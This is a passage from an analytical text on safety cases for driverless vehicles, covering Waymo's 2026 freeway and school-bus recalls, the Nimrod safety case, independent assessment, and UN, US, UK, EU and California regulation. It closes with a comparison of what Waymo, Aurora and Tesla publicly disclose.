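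On 19 November Waymo filed two more recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles with fifth- or sixth-generation systems. One concerns closed freeway lanes. The June recall had covered only the fifth generation, so Waymo needs to show that any new repair works on both. By the end of November it still had no final remedy for the closed-lane defect and was relying on the freeway halt.

The other recall concerns intersections where a person directs the traffic. According to The Straits Times, it followed a collision in which a car followed an officer's directions and something then temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Waymo had completed the update for this recall on 6 November. A repair has to make the car retain an instruction, or wait, when it can no longer detect the person who gave it.

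### Deciding when to return

An operator that has withdrawn from freeways needs evidence that its fix works before it returns. Waymo's engineers had recordings of 13 incidents from the spring and could replay them with the new software. The update must pass all 13, but it could still fail when a contractor places the cones differently. The engineers could vary the spacing of the cones, the lighting, the position of work vehicles and how surrounding traffic behaves, then stage the hardest versions on a test track.

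The next check is on real freeways. A careful return might start with a few cars in one city, with trained people behind the wheel, and extend to driverless cars only after those cars had handled a set number of closures correctly. Waymo's amended filing of 2 July gives the date the return began but no such number. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether Waymo's evidence was weak or was good but still failed to predict the autumn incidents.

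Waiting longer might not have helped. The incidents in the November recall began on 1 October, 14 weeks after the first cars returned. If there were none before that, a three-month trial would have ended without any. Ten weeks without roadworks on a route also provide no evidence about how the cars handle roadworks. Operators should therefore measure a trial by the number of relevant encounters, such as passing a closure at night where cones have been moved, rather than by weeks or miles.

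The incidents also came in clusters. Five cars entered construction zones on 19 April, seven on 18 May, three on 5 November and three on 9 November. These make up 18 of the 24 incidents, if Waymo's autumn count includes the cars at Burlingame. Cars with the same software are likely to make the same mistake at the same cones, so 100 safe passes at one closure are much weaker evidence of safety than one safe pass at each of 100 closures. The clusters also suggest that an operator could prevent some repeat incidents by immediately banning the whole fleet from a stretch of road when the first car enters a closed lane there, before anyone has found the cause.

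Before Waymo can return, California now requires it to show the department that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road hazards. Philip Koopman welcomed the ban as a firmer response than regulators had taken before, according to WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026). The condition would be stronger if the department said in advance what results would satisfy it, because a company and a regulator that both want the service back may otherwise settle for whatever results they have.

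### The case for correcting cars in service

Operators have a good argument for repairing faults as they appear. A fine for illegally passing a school bus may teach one human driver a lesson, but Waymo can correct every car once it finds the cause of the same mistake. It updated about 3,000 cars in 12 days in November 2025 and nearly 3,900 in two weeks in June 2026. Some faults also appear only in service, because no engineer thought to test for them.

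No one reported a collision in either series. Waymo says none resulted from the school-bus fault it recalled or from the closed-lane incidents in the autumn, and it mentions none from the spring in its June filing. Waymo argues that its cars could still detect and avoid people while passing a bus. That ability is a safeguard, since a car that wrongly enters a closed lane may still brake for a worker. But the cars had already misjudged the scene, and they may not have enough distance to stop for a child who steps out from behind a bus. The lack of collisions may be partly luck.

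Sharing software also spreads faults. The August 2025 update put the same mistake into thousands of cars within weeks. A company that can update its whole fleet quickly gains most from testing on a small part of it first. If Waymo had limited the August version to 5% of its cars for the first month of the school year, and those cars had met school buses as often as the rest, it would have avoided about 95% of the illegal passes that version caused that month. There would also have been fewer passes to reveal the fault, so Waymo would have needed to treat a single one as a reason to hold the release.

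### Who bears the risk during the repair

While a company looks for the cause of a fault, it continues to endanger people such as children at school buses and road crews in closed lanes. They did not agree to the risk, and most of them gain little from the service. Infobae reports that transport unions and road workers' associations have warned about driverless cars near maintenance crews, who normally rely on eye contact with a driver to avoid accidents. Passengers are exposed too, and someone booking a car in May had no reason to expect a police chase, but they did choose the ride.

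The company and its customers benefit most from continuing. Freeways matter to Waymo largely because they lead to airports, which Koopman describes as a huge part of the value the company could gain. When Waymo stops using freeways, it loses business and its passengers have slower trips. Limiting operations therefore shifts the burden of an unsolved fault from road crews to the people who profit from the service or choose to use it.

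Waymo could object that a halt also causes deaths if it sends passengers back to more dangerous human drivers. Billy Riggs of the University of San Francisco told a television station that automated vehicles remain safer than human drivers overall, though they often fail to understand context. But Waymo's 95% reduction in serious-injury crashes applies only to surface streets, so it isn't evidence of how many injuries a freeway halt would cause. The objection is stronger on city streets, but there Waymo could have avoided most school buses by staying off certain roads for a few hours each school day, without suspending the rest of its service.

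Medical researchers testing a new drug face a similar problem, and they usually need the patients' consent and a rule for stopping the trial early. A robotaxi company can't ask every child or road worker for consent, but it can agree on stopping rules with school districts and highway agencies. For example, after one confirmed illegal pass of a school bus, the company could suspend driving on bus routes during school hours until it has found the cause. Districts know those routes and times, and highway agencies know most planned closures, so they could also help the company keep its cars away from them.

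Waymo is continuing its freeway tests with trained specialists behind the wheel. The specialists may react too late to some mistakes, but they often have several seconds to take over when they see cones and a closed ramp ahead. This gives road crews more protection than they had from the driverless cars in the spring.

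## Who checks the argument

Waymo decided for itself in June 2026 that its cars could return to freeways, and by October they were entering closed lanes again. The seventh premise of the safety argument is that someone able to reject it has checked it. That person has to see the evidence, understand it and be free to reject the argument. Outsiders are freer to do this than company staff, whose jobs depend on the company, but they usually see much less of the evidence than staff do.

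### The Nimrod safety case

The MIT engineer Nancy Leveson warned that safety cases invite confirmation bias. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she argues that the people who write them also interpret doubtful results in the system's favour. She wants engineers to look instead for ways the system could cause harm.

The loss of a British military aircraft shows how badly a safety case can fail. On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance plane caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air, then exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior lawyer, investigated for the British government and concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that escaped fuel had most likely ignited on a very hot air duct. The danger had existed in the design for decades, and a safety case finished the year before the accident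 should have exposed it.

Haddon-Cave blamed the defence ministry, the manufacturer BAE Systems and the independent adviser QinetiQ. BAE Systems had left about 40% of the hazards open and 30% unclassified without making this clear to the ministry. QinetiQ had supported the work without checking it properly. Nearly everyone assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for some 30 years. A robotaxi company with a good crash record could reason the same way about a fault that has not yet hurt anyone.

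The Nimrod example supports Leveson's account of how people think more strongly than it supports her remedy. The team did analyse hazards, but did it badly because they already believed the plane was safe. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter and focus them on the main risks, and he suggested calling them "risk cases".

### Doubts that need an answer

One remedy is to make authors write down the objections to their own argument. A *defeater* is a recorded reason why a claim, or the support for it, might be wrong. In *Eliminative Argumentation* (2015), Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein of Carnegie Mellon University propose that confidence in a claim should grow only as engineers eliminate its defeaters. Their three kinds are easy to apply to the claim that a robotaxi stays stopped for a school bus until the bus's signals end:

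| Kind of defeater | Example | What would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Rebutting: the claim may be false | A car has passed a bus whose stop arm was out | A known cause, a repair and enough later encounters without a repeat |
| Undermining: the evidence may be unsound | The tests used older software than the cars now run | New tests of the current version |
| Undercutting: the evidence may be sound but not support the claim | Engineers tested the prediction software and the stopping feature separately | A test of the two together |

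The last of these doubts describes the fault that Waymo released in August 2025.

Recording defeaters partly answers Leveson's objection because engineers get credit for finding problems. But a team that chooses its own doubts can choose easy ones, and it can't record a doubt that nobody has thought of, such as one about ice on truck roofs. The method also fails if managers approve a release without reading the list of doubts. BAE Systems had a record of its open hazards, and the ministry still accepted the Nimrod safety case.

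### Assessors and the power to refuse

UL 4600 requires a company to have an independent assessor examine its safety case. The assessor may work for the company if independent enough of the team that did the work. The assessor checks whether the case covers the topics in the standard and whether the evidence supports the claims. A careful assessor could find a gap like the missing claim in Loba and colleagues' template. The assessor can't tell the company how much risk society should accept, because the standard sets no threshold.

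A second reviewer helps most when they can find evidence that the first did not have. Suppose a company's own reviewers miss one serious gap in five, and an outside assessor independently misses one in five of those that remain. Both then miss only 4% of the gaps. But if half of the gaps that the company missed leave no trace in the documents it hands over, the assessor misses all of that half and a fifth of the rest. That is 60% of the gaps the company missed, or 12% of all the gaps. An assessor who can interview engineers and search the incident log is therefore much more useful than one who receives only the finished file.

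Finding a gap in a safety case achieves little unless someone can hold back the release. Aurora's Safety Review Board and Waymo's Safety Board can do this when an engineer raises a doubt, but both belong to companies that lose money by waiting. A public authority doesn't have that conflict of interest, though it needs enough expertise to recognise a weak argument and enough access to find one.

### What the UN regulations require

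The UN's vehicle forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving on 24 June 2026 (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*). The rules have two versions because countries check vehicles in different ways. Under *type approval*, which the European Union uses, an authority examines a type of vehicle before the manufacturer may sell it. Under *self-certification*, which the United States uses, the manufacturer declares that its vehicles meet the rules, and the authority may investigate later. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries with type approval and covers cars, buses and trucks (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). The other version, a Global Technical Regulation, is for countries with either system.

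The manufacturer has to claim that the automated driving system is free from unreasonable risk. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026), the January draft also required the system to perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver. According to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, the draft requires the safety case to describe the operational design domain, identify the hazards and explain how the manufacturer deals with them, using evidence from simulation, test tracks and real roads. The performance requirements are written in words, such as that the driving behaviour "shall not cause a collision", without numerical limits.

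Authorities can check the argument in several ways, first by relying on audits of the manufacturer's *safety management system*, the procedures it uses to control risk from design until the end of service. Independent auditors from inside and outside the company repeat these audits periodically. They can find out whether staff investigate incidents and test updates as the procedures require, but they may not discover that staff reached the wrong conclusion about a particular construction zone.

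Authorities can also run their own tests. Guidance proposed by the European Commission would let assessors choose scenarios from the claims in the safety case and run them in simulation, according to GlobalAutoRegs. If an ADS mishandles one scenario in 20, then 20 tests chosen at random have a 64% chance of revealing it (1 − 0.95²⁰). If it mishandles one in 1,000, the chance is 2%. A small set of tests can therefore expose an exaggerated claim but provides almost no evidence about how the ADS handles the many rare situations it could meet.

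Another proposal would require the manufacturer to find the root cause of any collision during testing and, if the ADS had contributed, to show before approval that it had dealt with the problem. This is sensible because a single collision can reveal more than many runs without one. The proposed guidance is less demanding about laboratories, which would not need accreditation under the usual international standard for testing.

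After approval, the manufacturer must monitor its vehicles, investigate safety-relevant events and report them to the authorities. The vehicles also carry a device that records safety data. An authority can then compare the fleet's behaviour with the claims it accepted, without waiting for a journalist or a school district to complain.

Under type approval, a public authority must approve a vehicle before it can be used on the road, so much depends on which authority decides. Countries that apply the UN regulation generally accept each other's approvals. Switzerland asked whether the competence requirements also cover authorities that accept another country's approval, and Britain answered that they cover only the authority that grants it, according to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). A manufacturer therefore has to convince only one competent authority, and that authority's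 mistakes can spread to other countries. China plans a national regulation with more detailed provisions.

The drafters left some difficult subjects for later, including remote assistance and improvements to the safety case requirements. In October the European Commission proposed that manufacturers have an emergency recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026), and San Francisco's power cut shows why such a plan is necessary.

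### The SELF DRIVE Act

The United States does not have to adopt the UN text, and Congress has been considering its own law. Representative Bob Latta introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026) on 5 February. It would forbid a manufacturer to sell an ADS or a vehicle equipped with one unless it had developed a safety case. The case would have to contain:

- a description of the hardware and software, including sensors, brakes, steering and backups
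- the complete ODD and how the ADS performs the driving task within it
- the engineering methods, including every hazard analysis
- an analysis of safety performance, with the acceptance criteria that the manufacturer used
- an explanation of how the ADS anticipates and responds to a potential crash
- a description of any system that warns other road users when the vehicle makes an emergency stop or pulls over
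- an explanation of how the vehicle meets a list of competencies, such as recognising the limits of its ODD, obeying traffic law and responding to school buses

These headings cover most of the first four premises but much less of what happens after release. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 7390* (2026), dated 8 February, lists the safety management system, the control of software changes, safety performance indicators and lessons from service, but all as optional. An operator could therefore leave out the material a reviewer would need to understand a fault like Waymo's school-bus fault, which arose from a software change and continued in service for weeks.

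Nobody outside the company would have to review the case. The manufacturer would complete one for each version of its ADS and give it to NHTSA on request. Commenting on an earlier draft, Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, told a House subcommittee in January that the safety case was a quiz that manufacturers write and grade themselves and "never have to turn in" (Brooks 2026). That is slightly too harsh because NHTSA could demand a copy, but the agency would have to know what to ask for and would probably ask after something had gone wrong.

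Brooks's other main objection was that once a manufacturer had developed a safety case, a state could no longer prohibit the sale of its vehicles. He warned that this would weaken state and local power over matters such as traffic law, insurance and registration. The bill that Latta introduced three weeks later expressly preserves state authority over all three, and complying with it would not exempt a company from common-law liability. The bill does not mention permits for driverless operation, so courts might have to decide whether a state could still withdraw one. Their answer could affect state actions such as California's freeway order of November 2026.

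Manufacturers would have to report serious crashes to a national repository and, for five years, the miles their systems drove each quarter. Subject to rules on confidential business information, anyone could then calculate rough crash rates for companies that now publish no mileage. However, the repository would cover only crashes, so the illegal school-bus passes and closed-lane incidents would not appear in it unless a car hit something. Brooks wanted such incidents reported too, so that regulators could act before anyone was hurt.

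Supporters argue that one national rule would let companies deploy safer vehicles sooner. Hillary Cain of the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, an industry group, said that America must lead and that national standards were the best way to do it, according to Smart Cities Dive (2026). Representative Debbie Dingell, who had written the draft with Latta, withdrew her sponsorship and voted against the bill. It passed its subcommittee 12 to 11 on 10 February, and the bill tracker FastDemocracy lists no later action (*SELF DRIVE Act of 2026*, 2026).

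A separate proposal for trucks had far more support. A House committee approved it 62 to 2 in May as part of a large highway bill. The transport department would have two years to write a standard requiring manufacturers to show, through a safety case, that their trucks are at least as safe as those with human drivers (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026, *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles*). Despite the article's title, the full House had not voted on it.

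It still had not done so by the end of November, when Congress was expected to extend the existing highway law and leave negotiations to the next Congress, according to Land Line's *Dec. 11 highway bill deadline looms. What does it mean?* (2026). Bills that have not become law when the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027 will lapse, so supporters of either proposal would have to reintroduce it.

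### Driving tests and the Cybercab inquiry

NHTSA is also working on a different kind of requirement. Its head, Jonathan Morrison, wants to define "behavioral competencies" for automated vehicles and tests to measure them, so that a manufacturer can know "with certainty" whether its vehicle passes, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). He hopes to finish before President Trump's term ends in January 2029.

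Public tests suit American law, which requires vehicle standards to be objective. An inspector can measure whether a car stops for a school bus, but two competent inspectors may disagree about whether an argument is convincing. However, companies will prepare for the published tests, and a car that passes them all may still fail in situations they don't cover. Public tests would work best as a minimum for common situations, with a safety case for less common ones.

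Federal standards currently cover the vehicle's equipment, not how well its software drives. Readers can easily confuse the two in news about Tesla's Cybercab, a robotaxi designed without a steering wheel or pedals. In 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether Cybercabs in Austin comply with the federal standards, many of which assume a human driver. Amazon's robotaxi company, Zoox, had obtained an exemption, but Tesla had not applied for one, according to Bode (2026), in *Musk's Robotaxis Under Investigation For Dodging Safety Standards*, a sharply critical article.

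A finding by NHTSA on whether Tesla certified the Cybercab properly would not show, either way, how well the software drives or whether the car can handle a flooded road. Zoox's exemption doesn't prove that its vehicles drive well either. NHTSA has proposed dropping the brake pedal requirement for driverless vehicles, which would remove one obstacle for the Cybercab but provide no evidence about how it drives.

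### Britain, the European Union and California

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act requires government authorisation before a vehicle may legally drive itself. A company that runs vehicles with nobody in charge on board also needs an operator's licence. The Act makes it a crime to withhold safety information or give false safety information, an offence aimed at failures of disclosure like Cruise's.

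The European Union adopted its own rules for fully automated vehicles in 2022. Under these rules, an approval authority examines the manufacturer's safety documents, audits the manufacturer's safety management system and carries out tests. The manufacturer must then report on its vehicles in service. The UN regulation works in much the same way.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles controls the operation of autonomous vehicles by issuing separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one and commercial deployment. Another state agency licenses passenger services. The department can suspend a permit or restrict it to certain roads within days. It can therefore respond faster than an authority that approves designs, but it usually suspends a permit after an incident.

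### What the companies disclose

Much of the checking that outsiders do depends on what companies choose to publish, and Waymo, Aurora and Tesla have chosen differently.

| Company | What it publishes | Examples of outside scrutiny | What the public can't see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Its methods, its twelve release criteria, and crash counts with mileage | TÜV SÜD's audit of remote assistance; Swiss Re's comparison of insurance claims, done with Waymo | Its release thresholds and most test results |
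| Aurora | The upper levels of its safety case framework, its operating limits and total driverless miles | The federal trucking agency's review of its warning beacons | The evidence for each claim and its assessors' findings |
| Tesla | Crash statistics for its driver-assistance features and some details of its remote staff | NHTSA's inquiry into Cybercab certification | The safety argument for its driverless service |

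Each outside examination had a narrow scope. TÜV SÜD did not decide whether Waymo's cars are safe, and the trucking agency had no reason to judge how well Aurora's software drives. A company can accurately call such work independent and still lead readers to think that someone has checked the whole safety case. To judge an audit, a reader needs to know who paid for it, what the auditors compared, and which software version was in use.

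Tesla's record is the hardest to assess. In the early months of its robotaxi service, Tesla had NHTSA withhold its crash descriptions from the public files as confidential business information. Without those descriptions, readers can't tell whether a car was hit from behind while parked or drove into a fixed object.

Companies have some good reasons for secrecy. A full safety case may contain designs that competitors would copy or weaknesses that an attacker could exploit. Publication could also lead engineers to leave out some defeaters (reasons the safety argument might be wrong) if they expect a plaintiff's lawyer to read them. An assessor with a duty of confidentiality can see this material without making it public.

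Flexibility is also well justified, because a mine truck, a highway truck and a robotaxi need different evidence, and no regulator could write one set of tests for all three. But secrecy and flexibility are much harder to defend together. If a company chooses its own threshold and publishes it, critics can object that it is too lenient. If a regulator sets the threshold, the company can keep more of its evidence private and an inspector can still check the result. If the company chooses the threshold and keeps it secret, the public cannot distinguish a demanding safety case from a weak one.

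Companies could publish their main claims, the thresholds for their safety performance indicators and their monthly results without exposing their designs. Waymo already publishes crash data, and competitors would learn almost nothing about how its software works from monthly counts of school-bus encounters and illegal passes.
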